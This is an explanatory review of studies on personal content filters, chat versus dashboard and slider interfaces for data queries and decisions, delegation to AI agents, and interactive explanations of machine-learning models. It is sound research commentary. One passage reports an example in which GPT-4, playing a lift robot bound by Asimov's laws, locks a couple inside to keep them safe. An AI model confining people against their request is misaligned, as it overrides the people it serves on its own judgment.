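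Prompts performed best because they caught more unwanted comments, although the share of correct decisions was almost identical for all three methods. Prompts caught roughly eight more unwanted comments per 100 than rules did, so they must also have removed about eight more harmless ones. Some participants would have welcomed that trade-off because they hated seeing abuse. Others worried more about losing legitimate comments, and one feared ending up in an echo chamber.

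Prompts had a clearer advantage in speed. Participants using prompts reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes on average. They looked at 53 sample comments while writing prompts, compared with 127 for rules and 133 for labels, which matters when many of the comments are abusive. But the rule-based filters were still catching more and more comments when time ran out, so a longer session might have narrowed the gap further.

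### What each method suited

Participants' rankings of the three methods showed no significant overall preference. They found labelling the least demanding and least frustrating, and it suited people who could recognise unwanted comments but couldn't explain what made them unwanted. It annoyed people who already had a clear criterion and couldn't find comments to illustrate it.

Prompts suited preferences that were clear but general, such as removing all calls for violence. Rules suited specific topics. One participant would have used them to avoid news of a distressing event, such as a bombing, because a short list of words would be enough. Participants also understood the mistakes of rules best and felt more in control of them, but couldn't always fix them. One person listed attacks and organisations, but a comment can contain a phrase from each list without attacking an organisation.

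All three methods were hard to refine. Participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comment instead of narrowing the ones they had, so precision stopped improving. With prompts, the model's decisions could also be baffling. It removed "Jessica is the best" for someone who had asked it to remove harmful descriptions, and it sometimes kept comments that users had pasted into their prompts as examples of what to remove.

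Some people responded by writing rule-like prompts, such as "Remove texts that refer to people as stupid, dumb, idiots", with more insults listed after these. They hoped the model would catch misspellings without extending the list to other ideas. Others pasted in more and more examples. Newer models would probably make fewer odd mistakes, but they still wouldn't have information about where a particular user draws the line between rudeness and abuse.

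Three of the same researchers, Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025), then tried to make refinement easier in *Promptimizer*. They divide a prompt into a general description, a list of what to catch and a list of what not to catch. The user picks a mistake and explains why it is wrong. The software suggests changes to the prompt and estimates how many mistakes each would fix or introduce.

Sixteen people compared this with software that rewrote prompts automatically from their labels. Three rounds of guided changes raised the average F1 score from 0.57 to 0.64, so refinement doesn't have to stall. The automatic method reached 0.63. All 16 still preferred to guide the changes, although they found it mentally demanding. They also rated their changes as more effective than the automatic ones. They may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, or overrated the results because of the effort they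 had put in.

### Editing what a classifier has learned

When a system learns from examples, people can also correct it by changing what it has learned. In *explanatory debugging*, the system shows the reasons for its predictions and the user edits those reasons. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested this in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), using a program that sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders.

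The program compares how often each word appears in the two folders. Suppose "Canadian" is twice as common in hockey messages, "pitcher" is six times as common in baseball messages, and the folders are the same size. A message containing both words has odds of 2 × 1/6, or 1 to 3, of being about hockey, a probability of 25%. Each word has a pair of bars showing its weight. If the user drags up the hockey bar for "Canadian" so that the word counts as 12 times as common in hockey messages, the odds become 12 × 1/6, or 2 to 1, and the message moves to the hockey folder. Users can also add or remove words and undo any change.

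In a 30-minute experiment, 40 people used this version, while 37 could only label messages. Those with the bars then scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the program worked, against 10.4 for the others. They could see a similar display of words during the test, so the score partly measures how well they could read it. They still did poorly on questions about the effect of folder size, averaging 1.8 out of 8.

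Their classifiers were also better, with an average F1 of 0.85 against 0.77. But in this comparison, the classifiers of people who only labelled messages could use just ten words, chosen by the software. When the researchers rebuilt the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages, labelling alone scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. The people who only labelled had each labelled 182 messages, compared with 47 for those who had the bars. Editing the weights therefore helps most when there are few examples, and it can distract people from labelling when there are plenty.

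In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a sharper conflict between understanding and accuracy. They showed 43 people rules that approximated how a neural network predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease. One group could only read the rules, another could rewrite them, and a third could rewrite them with help from an AI. The network then changed to follow the edited rules.

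People who had edited the rules were much better at predicting what the AI would do. For house prices, those who edited by hand correctly predicted 82.5% of its answers before seeing an explanation, compared with 61.6% for those who only read the rules. But editing by hand cut the AI's average accuracy on the original data from 78.9% to 59.8%; it was 69.9% when people edited with AI help. People can more easily predict a system that follows their own rules, even when the rules are bad.

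### When a model interprets the rules

A program applies a keyword rule or a word weight exactly as the user set it, but a language model has to interpret a written rule, and its interpretation may differ from the author's. This matters beyond personal filters because platforms are starting to give their moderation policies directly to language models. Palla (2025) names and analyses this approach in *Policy-as-Prompt*.

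*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 plays a robot operating a lift. The robot has to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids it to injure a human or to allow one to come to harm through inaction. The city is in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple ask to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locks them in the lift to keep them safe. Few readers would have predicted this response from the law, even though it is short and easy to read.

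He and colleagues then had five open models judge whether chatbot replies complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the cases. A single dissenting model was enough for a case to count as disagreement, and some rules are very vague, such as one requiring a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Still, a person who reads such a rule learns little about how any one model will apply it.

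The models also tended to interpret rules broadly, which was a common complaint about prompts in the filter experiment. Telling all five models how to interpret a rule, or rewriting it to be clearer, generally reduced disagreement among them. But models can agree on an interpretation that the rule's author didn't intend.

Adding detail to a policy can change decisions a great deal. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that detailed enforcement instructions roughly halved how often models flagged posts and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. But *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that, for slurs reclaimed by members of the targeted group, explicit definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than they changed the decisions. A moderator who adds a definition and then reads an explanation that cites it could wrongly conclude that the definition decided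 the case.

One response is to make the model read literally. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a filter instructed to judge only what is in a post and never to apply a rule that requires inference. These instructions should make the filter more predictable, but if it followed them strictly, it would probably miss "Someone should pay her a visit tonight", for the same reason a keyword rule does.

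Another approach is to have the model interpret the rule once, in advance. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a system that translates plain-language rules about who may access what into code. The user can inspect and edit each stage of the translation, and a program then runs the resulting code. This works for conditions that a program can check, such as whether someone is a manager, but not for conditions such as whether something is a veiled threat, because no one has a simple test for that.

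People who write rules that a model has to interpret each time need to test them on cases. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) presents a tool in which users build up a set of test cases as they revise a prompt and compare the old and new outputs side by side. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) built *PolicyPad*, a shared editor in which experts write a policy for a chatbot and see how its replies change in saved conversations.

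Twenty-two experts in mental health and law worked in small groups to write policies for a chatbot, using PolicyPad and a simpler editor with a chatbot beside it. With PolicyPad, 51.9% of their policy statements contained ideas missing from existing published policies, compared with 18.2% with the simpler editor. Other experts rated the two sets of policies about equally important and agreed with them to about the same extent. The study did not measure how reliably the chatbot followed the policies, although participants could see its replies improve as they wrote.

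Users can work out what a keyword filter will catch, though a preview saves them the effort. They can't do this for a rule that a model interprets, so the preview is the main evidence of what that rule does. It covers only the cases someone thought to test, and it can go out of date even if the rule doesn't change, because a new version of the model may interpret the same words differently.

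## Experiments on finding information and making decisions

A comment filter applies the same conditions to every new comment, but someone searching a database may need a set of conditions only once. Suppose a factory manager wants to find the machines that ran slowly last week. The database has fields for times and dates but no field for "slow", so either the manager or the software has to define it.

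### From a question to a query

A structured query form makes the manager decide. They choose a field such as "average cycle time" (how long a machine takes to finish one part), an operator such as "more than" and a value such as 60 seconds, then enter two dates. The software joins these conditions into a query:

average cycle time > 60 seconds AND date from 1 June to 7 June

A dynamic query does the same job with sliders. Each slider sets one condition, and the software reruns the whole query whenever the user moves a slider. As the manager raises the limit on cycle time, machines disappear from the screen. The manager still has to choose the field, but doesn't need to know beforehand that 60 seconds is a sensible limit.

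In chat, the manager types "Which machines ran slowly last week?" and a language model picks the field, operator, value and dates. The model writes a query or calls a ready-made tool, such as one for filtering or averaging. The software fetches the result, and the model puts it into a sentence.

These choices can change the answer. Suppose machine A usually takes 40 seconds per part but took 50 last week, while machine B always takes 70. The answer is B if "slowly" means more than 60 seconds per part, but A if it means slower than usual. "Last week" could also mean the past seven days or the last full week from Monday to Sunday.

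The manager has to decide all of this to fill in the form, although a form with no field for a machine's usual speed can't express the second meaning. A chatbot that replies "Machine B ran slowly last week" has made these decisions without telling the manager. It could list the conditions it used or ask what the manager meant, but a chat interface doesn't require it to do either.

### Sliders against typed English

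Williamson and Shneiderman tested dynamic queries in *The Dynamic HomeFinder* (1992). Their program showed homes for sale as dots on a map of the Washington area, and users set limits on price and number of bedrooms with sliders. Eighteen psychology students used it to answer questions about 944 imaginary homes. They also used Q&A, a commercial program that turned typed English into database queries, and printed lists sorted by price, bedrooms or neighbourhood. The researchers timed them until they found the right answer:

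| Task | Typed English | Sliders | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the price of the cheapest flat | 93 s | 46 s | 31 s |
| Find the neighbourhood with the most expensive houses | 93 s | 73 s | 98 s |
| Find a home that meets several conditions | 145 s | 58 s | 125 s |
| Find large homes that are unusually cheap | 190 s | 59 s | 136 s |

The differences were significant for every task except the one about neighbourhoods. Paper was quickest for finding the cheapest flat, presumably because one of the lists was sorted by price. In a fifth task, students had to describe how prices varied across the area. More than half couldn't do this within four minutes by typing, but all except one managed it with the sliders and map.

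Q&A often misinterpreted the students' requests. Some asked for the "cheaper" house when they meant the cheapest, and the program listed every house that cost less than average. Others typed "more than 5 bedrooms" when they wanted five or more, or "and" where the program required "or". A request for homes in Potomac and Chevy Chase, read literally, matches nothing because no home is in both places. A current language model would interpret nearly all of these requests correctly, so the times are weak evidence about chat today.

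Students were also unsure whether they had asked Q&A the right question, even though it restated each request as a list of conditions and asked for approval before running it. Sometimes the correct answer was on the screen and they missed it. A few rephrased their question several times and accepted an answer only if it came up each time. So a chatbot today that lists its conditions may not reassure people much either. With sliders, people could change a condition and see how the results changed, and nobody reported feeling lost.

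Williamson and Shneiderman also listed the weaknesses of dynamic queries. Sliders need data that has an order, so they are of little use for text. The screen can't fit a large number of fields, and it is hard to offer queries that use "or" or "not". Programmers had to build each interface for one particular database, and even adding a field such as the local crime rate took considerable work.

### A map or a table of results

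Speier and Morris (2000), in *Mitigating Information Overload*, compared the HomeFinder with a structured query form. They asked 260 students to choose five homes to visit from about 1,000. The form listed its results in a table, with all the details of each home in one row. In the HomeFinder, students had to click on a home's dot to read its details.

In the easy tasks, only three to five homes met the criteria. Students found an average of 2.5 of the five best homes with the form and 0.7 with the sliders. In the hard tasks, about 200 homes met the essential criteria, and students had to weigh other preferences to find the best value. They found more of the five best homes with the sliders, an average of 0.23 compared with 0.12 with the form.

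In a 2003 journal article, Speier and Morris reported the same pattern, with students more accurate using text on simple tasks and visual queries on complex ones. Workload was lower with the visual interface on both. But for each kind of task, students also spent more time with the interface that gave more accurate results, so extra effort may account for some of the difference in accuracy.

The sliders' advantage in the hard tasks of the earlier experiment is also less impressive when compared with random choice. Someone who picked five of the 200 suitable homes at random would find an average of 0.125 homes from the best five, about as many as students found with the form. On a second measure, which gave partial credit for good homes outside the top five, students averaged 10.5 points with the sliders and 5.9 with the form, while random picks would average about 9.4. Neither interface helped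 students much in comparing the 200 homes.

The "text" interface in the 2000 study was a form, so its success in the easy tasks is not evidence for chat. The table probably helped a lot, because it let students compare homes without opening them one by one. A designer could put the same table under a set of sliders.

People's preferences have been inconsistent too. In a 2007 test of four interfaces, each with a different query language, users clearly preferred writing full sentences. But in a test published in 2012, casual users preferred a form, and experts found building queries as graphs most intuitive.

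### A factory dashboard against a chatbot

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, tested a modern chatbot on questions much like the one about slow machines. Twenty people explored the same invented factory data with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and with a commercial dashboard of charts and tables. The dashboard only displayed the factory's figures, unlike the one in the loan study by He and colleagues, which explained a model's predictions.

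Each person did one task of finding a fact and one of making a decision with each interface, so ten people used the chatbot for any given task and ten used the dashboard. Asterisks mark significant differences:

| Task | Time with the chatbot | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Find the day in February with the highest energy use | 41% less* | The same |
| Find one machine's idle time in the first week of March | 8% more | No significant difference |
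| Choose the cutting machine on which an automatic power-off would save most | 46% less* | Higher with the chatbot* |
| Choose a cutting, an assembly and a testing machine for an urgent order | 30% more | No significant difference |

Participants reported lower workload with the chatbot on all four tasks, but the difference was significant only on the first. These results are fragile. Of them, only the workload difference on the first task would remain significant after a standard correction for making four comparisons.

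The power-off task suited the chatbot because the answer required several steps. People using the dashboard had to find how long each machine sat idle and how much power it drew, then work out and compare the costs. The chatbot could do all of this from one question. In interviews, participants said that using the dashboard meant reopening views, sorting, and remembering or writing down numbers. One participant zoomed in on a machine and couldn't find the way back.

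Twelve participants rated the chatbot more useful, two the dashboard, and six rated them equally. When asked which they would use if speed mattered, 15 chose the chatbot and three the dashboard. For a direct answer, 14 chose the chatbot and two the dashboard. But for high confidence in the information, 18 chose the dashboard, two said both equally, and nobody chose the chatbot.

They reasonably explained that the dashboard let them see the figures behind an answer. With the chatbot, some repeated a question to see whether the answer changed, as the students had done with Q&A in 1992. Others challenged its answers, and one wanted to know how the system retrieved information before believing it. This checking used up some of the time and effort the chatbot had saved.

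People do not always rely on what they say they would rely on. Participants often used the chatbot's answers to finish a task while doubting that the answers were right. In the power-off task, those who used the chatbot made better choices than those who used the dashboard. Asked which interface had made them feel more confident during the experiment, eight participants named the chatbot, eight the dashboard and four both.

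Eighteen of the 20 participants had a background in computer science, so they probably knew more than most people about how chatbots go wrong. A less technical group might have been less suspicious of the chatbot or more confused by the dashboard. The researchers also had some reason to want either system to do well, because they built the chatbot themselves and one of them holds a senior position at Zerynth, the company behind the dashboard.

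### When the advice is wrong

In *To Trust or Not To Trust*, Gupta, Basu and colleagues (2022) planted errors to see whether people would catch them, which Figliè and colleagues did not do. They asked people to find the one house that met all of a student's requirements, such as a maximum rent. Some people told a chatbot the requirements and others entered them in a web form, and both interfaces then recommended a house. The recommendation was always wrong for half of the participants, and right for the other half as long as they had entered the requirements correctly. Everyone could accept the recommendation or look through the full list of houses.

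The researchers recruited 240 people and analysed 456 searches, two from each person who completed the study properly:

| | Chat, accurate | Form, accurate | Chat, inaccurate | Form, inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right house | 65% | 63% | 42% | 53% |
| Looked at all the houses | 38% | 72% | 65% | 86% |
| Average time (minutes) | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Trust score out of 5 | 3.87 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 2.37 |

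This comes close to the fair test of false authority described earlier, because the same system gave the same kinds of advice through both interfaces. The results partly support the critics of chat. When the advice was wrong, people using chat were less likely to look at the alternatives. They also chose the right house less often, though that gap could be due to chance.

But people using chat also responded more to the quality of the advice. They looked at the full list 27 percentage points more often when the advice was bad, compared with 14 points for people using the form. Their trust also fell when the advice was bad, while trust in the form was equally low whether its advice was right or wrong. Most people using the form went through the whole list even when the recommendation was correct, which took time and didn't improve their choices.

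The "trust" score used by Gupta and colleagues largely measured how much participants liked the interface. It averaged answers to eight groups of questions, on matters such as ease of use and the quality of recommendations, and six of those groups also made up the separate satisfaction score. Participants may simply have disliked this particular web form.

*User interactions with chatbot interfaces vs. Menu-based interfaces* (Nguyen, Sidorova and Torres, 2022) found the opposite preference. People were less satisfied with a chatbot than with menus, felt less in control and reported a higher mental load. We can learn little about current chatbots from either of these 2022 experiments. The housing chatbot ran on older software that picked out requirements from what people typed and offered buttons with suggested replies. Figliè and colleagues suspect that Nguyen's chatbot was also an older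 kind, and think this may be why their own participants found chatting less demanding.

A fluent modern chatbot that answers directly might be harder to resist. Figliè and colleagues cite 2024 work by Nicolas Spatola, which found that direct answers from a chatbot can make people rely on it more, particularly under time pressure. They contrast this with their own participants' preference for the dashboard when confidence mattered, but the two findings are compatible. Their participants were imagining a decision that called for care, and most chose the chatbot when asked about speed instead. A manager could prefer the dashboard for important decisions and still accept the chatbot's answer when short of time.

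### Handing the task to an agent

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) studied when people let an AI agent find and change information for them. They gave 73 students 16 small tasks in a program for managing a website, such as deleting a post or counting the users of a given nationality. One group used only the program's ordinary pages. A second group also had an AI assistant that could do the tasks for them, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible.

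People in the third group clicked an average of 5.7 times per task, compared with 8.1 for those who had a free choice and 10 for those without the assistant. But the three groups' average times of 47, 52 and 48 seconds didn't differ significantly. The time spent writing a request, waiting for the assistant and checking its work may have cancelled out the time saved on clicking.

Contrary to what they had expected, Dizon and colleagues found no sign that people delegated less when a mistake could do more damage. People with access to the assistant sent it an average of 0.39 messages for each task that involved deleting something, about the same as for tasks that only involved looking something up. Differences between people mattered much more, accounting for roughly half of the variation. Some people used the assistant for many of the tasks and others hardly at all, even in the group told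 to rely on it.

The students had little reason to be careful, since deleting a post from a test website does no harm. Counting messages also can't show whether they worded risky requests more carefully or checked the results more closely. Still, Dizon and colleagues sensibly conclude that designers shouldn't rely on users to hold back from delegating dangerous actions. They recommend giving the agent's actions previews, confirmation steps and an undo function, all at least as strong as those in the ordinary interface.

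### Which tasks suit which interface

Researchers have used "simple" and "complex" to mean different things, so these labels don't explain the conflicting results. For Speier and Morris, a hard task had about 200 acceptable homes and required trade-offs between them, which gives people a reason to browse. For Figliè and colleagues, a hard task required people to combine more pieces of information but still had one best answer. A program could calculate that answer, which gives people a reason to let it do so.

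It also matters whether people can state their question in advance. A chatbot can directly answer a complete question such as "On which day did the factory use most energy?" But someone looking for a bargain may not know what counts as cheap until they have seen what is available. Sliders let them find out, and a map can reveal a pattern they hadn't thought to ask about. Similarly, one participant in the factory experiment chose the dashboard for when they didn't yet know what to ask and the chatbot for when they did.

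The number of steps a request replaces matters just as much. Chat saved time when people would otherwise have had to collect and multiply figures for several machines, but not when they needed a single figure for a named machine, because typing the question took as long as finding the number. In the 3D city experiment described earlier, typing was faster because one sentence replaced a series of menu choices.

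Figliè and colleagues cite research by Liu, Rietz and Maedche suggesting that conversation suits occasional use, while a graphical interface helps people build skill over time. The city experiment fits this, because typing's lead over the menus shrank from one session to the next. Most of the other experiments lasted an hour or less, so they tested beginners. A manager who opens the same dashboard every morning would spend less time finding their way around it than a beginner.

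Designers can combine these features with a chatbot. For example, the chatbot could answer the question about slow machines by filling in a query form that shows "average cycle time", "more than 60 seconds" and the dates beside a table of the results. The manager wouldn't have to find the right fields, and could still see that the software had used a fixed limit for "slowly". If they had meant "slower than usual", they could change that condition and see machine A replace machine B in the table.

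## Experiments on understanding a model by changing its inputs

A query form shows the conditions that the software applied, but a model trained on thousands of past loans may have no short list of conditions to show. A loan officer who wants to know why the model rejected an applicant can instead experiment by changing one of the applicant's details, keeping the others fixed, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

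### How to probe a model

The What-If Tool lets people who build models test how changing the inputs affects a prediction, with very little programming. According to Wexler and colleagues, the tool can also compare several models, show how one model behaves on different parts of the data, and apply several measures of fairness. A version for loan officers can be much simpler, with a copy of the applicant's profile, a slider or menu for each detail, and the prediction beside the profile.

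A partial dependence curve shows the average effect of one feature, whereas editing one profile shows only how the model treats that applicant. To draw the curve for income, the software sets every applicant's income to $20,000, runs the model on all of them and averages the predictions. It repeats this for $30,000, $40,000 and so on, and joins the averages into a line.

A counterfactual tool reports the smallest change that would reverse the decision, such as "approved if income were $5,000 higher". The designer has to define "smallest", because the data don't determine whether $5,000 more income is a bigger change than one fewer dependant.

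### What exploration can miss

Suppose a lender's model approves people only if they have a credit history and earn more than $60,000. An applicant earns $40,000 and has no credit history. The loan officer changes the income to $100,000, and the model still rejects the applicant. The officer then restores the original income and adds a credit history, but the model rejects the applicant again. The officer may conclude that neither income nor credit history matters, even though the model's decision depends only on those two details.

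The other methods also miss things. Suppose half of all applicants have a credit history, 40% earn more than $60,000, and the two are unrelated. The model requires both, so it approves 20% of applicants. The curve for income stays at 0% up to $60,000 and then jumps to 50%. The curve correctly shows that income matters, but no applicant has a 50% chance of approval. Earning more than $60,000 takes applicants with a credit history from certain rejection to certain approval, while the model rejects those without one at any income.

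Many tools also give each feature an importance score called a Shapley value. These scores divide up the gap between the average prediction (here 20%) and the prediction for this applicant (0%). Learning either fact first lowers the chance of approval from 20% to zero, and learning the other then changes nothing. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each fact a score of −10 percentage points. Fixing only one problem would gain the applicant nothing, but an officer could easily take the scores to mean that it would gain 10 points. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues warn in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021) that such scores hide how features combine.

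A counterfactual works best here because the search can change both details at once and show that the applicant needs a credit history and an income just over $60,000. But for someone who already has a credit history, it would show only the income requirement. An officer who saw only that case wouldn't learn that a credit history is also required.

Users could change two features at a time, but the loan profiles in the experiment by He and colleagues had 11 features. That makes 55 pairs for each applicant, not counting the different values each feature could take.

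### Learning to predict an algorithm

People can still learn a lot by changing inputs, at least when the model is simple. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people to work out how an algorithm sorted applicants to a master's programme into four grades, from strong reject to strong accept. Some could change an applicant's test scores and other attributes and see the resulting decision. Others could only browse a fixed set of applicants. Within each group, some also saw a bar chart of how the attributes added up to the decision.

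Participants then answered 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. To stop people from answering by common sense, the researchers hid the names of some attributes. The average numbers of correct answers were:

| | Could change the applicant | Could only browse |
|---|---|---|
| Saw how the attributes added up | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Saw only the decision | 6.9 | 5.2 |

People who got only a list of the attributes averaged 4.6. Changing the inputs added about two correct answers compared with browsing, and seeing the chart added about one. Those who could change the inputs also took almost five minutes longer. They appear to have had the interface during the quiz, so they may have used it to test some answers.

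The algorithm also suited this kind of exploration. It added up weighted attributes, so a higher test score had the same effect on the total whatever else was in the application. The lender's rule isn't additive, so people exploring it one detail at a time would probably have learned less.

None of the interfaces changed how much people trusted the algorithm. Some participants were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, however well they understood it. Others thought it would miss exceptional cases. These objections are reasonable, and explaining the algorithm better doesn't resolve them.

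### Better explanations without better decisions

Predicting what a model will do is a different skill from deciding whether to follow it. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested the second skill in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, using three tasks with 1,296 participants each. In two tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release before trial. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

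Some participants saw the model's prediction with the important features highlighted. Others could also change the inputs by moving sliders for a defendant's age and previous arrests or deleting words from a biography. The researchers expected this to help people catch the model's mistakes, but those who used the interactive version made no better decisions than the others and agreed with wrong predictions no less often. They took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. In the two tasks about defendants, they also rated the help as more useful.

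These models also added up weighted features, so hidden combinations of features can't explain the failure. A likelier reason is that the sliders showed how age affected the model's predictions but not whether that effect was justified. The model for predicting breaches of release terms was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over. Its accuracy was about 68% for people in that age range and 55% for younger people, little better than a coin toss. A user who sets the slider to 20 still gets a prediction, with no indication that the training data included nobody that young.

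The sliders may even have drawn people's attention to the wrong features. In that task, the best predictors were previous arrests, previous convictions and failures to appear in court. People who had used the interactive version were less likely to name these as important and more likely to name age. In the reoffending task, they more often named race and sex. Liu and colleagues worry that this reinforces existing biases, although race was among the three strongest predictors in the reoffending data.

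Many people also don't know what to do with such a tool. In a pilot study with 15 participants, one said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Some ignored the controls unless prompted, and others played with them at great length.

Counterfactuals save people from choosing what to change, but they may not learn much from a single example. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared counterfactuals that gave one value for each feature with ones that gave a range. For a house's floor area, the single value might be 120 square metres and the range 110 to 140. The 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of an AI. One group received no explanation, one received importance scores, and the other two each received one kind of counterfactual.

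Only the group with ranges made significantly better estimates than the group with no explanation. The researchers call this clear superiority, but the three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another. When participants later guessed what the AI would predict for new houses, no group did better than the rest. So the ranges seem to have helped people use the prediction in front of them without teaching them how the AI worked.

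Participants could then choose between the AI's estimate and their own. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI's estimate more often than those who had seen no explanation, but only when they had all ten details of the house. When the researchers hid three of the details, most people in every group chose the AI's estimate. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so following the AI was usually sensible. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ranges help people reject bad advice.

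### Asking the model's explainer a question

Users of a dashboard of what-if tools and charts need to know which one to use. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) built a chat interface so that users wouldn't have to choose. A user can type "What would happen if we increased BMI by 10?" about patients over 30, and the system replies that the share predicted to have diabetes would rise from 53% to 70%.

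A language model translates the question into a command in a small programming language, which has operations such as filtering the data, changing a feature and finding counterfactuals. Ordinary software runs the command and puts the result into a prewritten sentence. The language model can mistranslate the question, but it can't make up the numbers in the answer.

Forty-five healthcare workers and 13 machine-learning professionals compared a chat system with a popular dashboard for understanding a model that predicted diabetes. They answered five multiple-choice questions with each, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. If "could not determine" is counted as a wrong answer, the healthcare workers got about 79% right by chat and 49% with the dashboard, while the machine-learning professionals got 94% and 46%. The median time per question was 76 seconds by chat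 and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

73% of the healthcare workers and 54% of the professionals said they would be more likely to use the chat interface in future. But one professional said they would "almost always rather look at the data" themselves.

This is strong evidence that chat can help people find facts about a model. Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about which features mattered most for a particular patient. To answer them, people had to open the right tab, choose the right patient and rank the features, whereas in chat they only had to ask. Chat had the same advantage in the factory experiment described earlier, where one question replaced several steps. But Slack and colleagues didn't ask anyone to diagnose a patient or decide whether to believe a prediction.

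### Five ways to explain a loan decision

He and colleagues asked 306 participants to judge ten loan applications each, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice. The researchers chose the applications so that the AI was right on seven of the ten. One group got the advice with no explanation. A second group got the advice and a dashboard with five tools, including what-if editing, counterfactuals and partial dependence curves.

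The other three groups reached the same tools through a conversation. Two versions used the buttons and menus mentioned earlier. One of these also steered people towards the features they had said mattered most to them, to encourage them to question their first answer. The third version ran on GPT-4 and let people type freely.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Buttons | Buttons with steering | Language model |
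|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

The last two rows show how often people accepted right advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong (self-reliance). Every kind of explanation significantly reduced self-reliance. People using the language model kept a right first answer against wrong advice only 11% of the time, significantly less often than people using the dashboard. Each person's self-reliance score depends on at most three loans, because the AI made only three mistakes, but the averages differ too much for that to explain the pattern.

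Explanations also seemed to help people accept good advice, but this gain was significant only for the basic button version and would not meet the stricter threshold the researchers set for testing several hypotheses. People therefore took more advice, both good and bad, and their final accuracy hardly changed. It averaged 64.5% across all groups, below the 70% they would have achieved by copying the AI every time.

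He and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding or trust between the button versions and the dashboard, though the button versions scored slightly higher on some ratings. These results don't support the claim in their abstract that conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard. On one of three trust scales, which covered how understandable and predictable the AI seemed, people with the dashboard or buttons gave higher ratings than people with no explanation.

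The objective test of understanding compared people's top three features with the AI's. The language model group scored significantly lower on it than the other groups that received explanations. The test is imperfect because someone who understood the AI but disagreed with it would score low. But these participants agreed with the AI as often as participants in any other group, so disagreement is unlikely to explain their result.

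They also opened the curves showing a feature's general effect less often, 3.6 times on average compared with about 14 in the button versions, and used the what-if and counterfactual tools more. Some asked the chatbot whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. He and colleagues suspect that its fluent explanations made the AI seem more convincing. That is plausible, but the researchers added this group as a follow-up and recruited it separately. Because its members weren't randomly assigned, they may have differed from the other participants to begin with.

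People who used the language model followed more of the AI's mistakes than those given no explanation, even though they took almost three times as long. Laziness therefore also seems an unlikely cause.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes 2002 experiments by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil that demonstrated this. Participants rated how well they understood everyday things such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how some of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. This overconfidence, called the illusion of explanatory depth, was greater for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities or procedures such as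 cooking pasta.

One explanation is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker, and who wants instructions rather than an explanation of short-range radio. What-if tools could easily encourage the same confusion. A loan officer who can change a model's decision by raising the income has learned to operate the model, but may know very little about why it decides as it does.

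Chromik and colleagues tested for the illusion with a model that predicted whether borrowers would miss a payment. Participants saw a table of loan requests, with each detail coloured by its Shapley value, and could also make up a request and see the prediction. In the larger of two studies, 107 people rated their understanding five times on a scale from 1 to 7:

| After | Average rating |
|---|---|
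| Seeing predictions with no explanation | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model worked | 4.61 |
| Predicting its output for eight questions | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.64 |

Participants answered an average of 2.7 of the eight questions correctly, when guessing at random would have given them 1.9. The explanations had raised their confidence, and taking the test didn't lower it, but once they saw their scores, it fell below where it had been before they saw any explanation. In the other study, 40 people worked with a moderator present and spent more than twice as long exploring. Their confidence fell as soon as they had to write an explanation, but they did only slightly better on the test, with an average of 2.9 correct answers.

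No group took the test without seeing explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations taught people anything. It does show that people's own reports are a poor measure of whether they understand a model. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, as the chart of how the attributes added up improved people's scores but not their sense of understanding.

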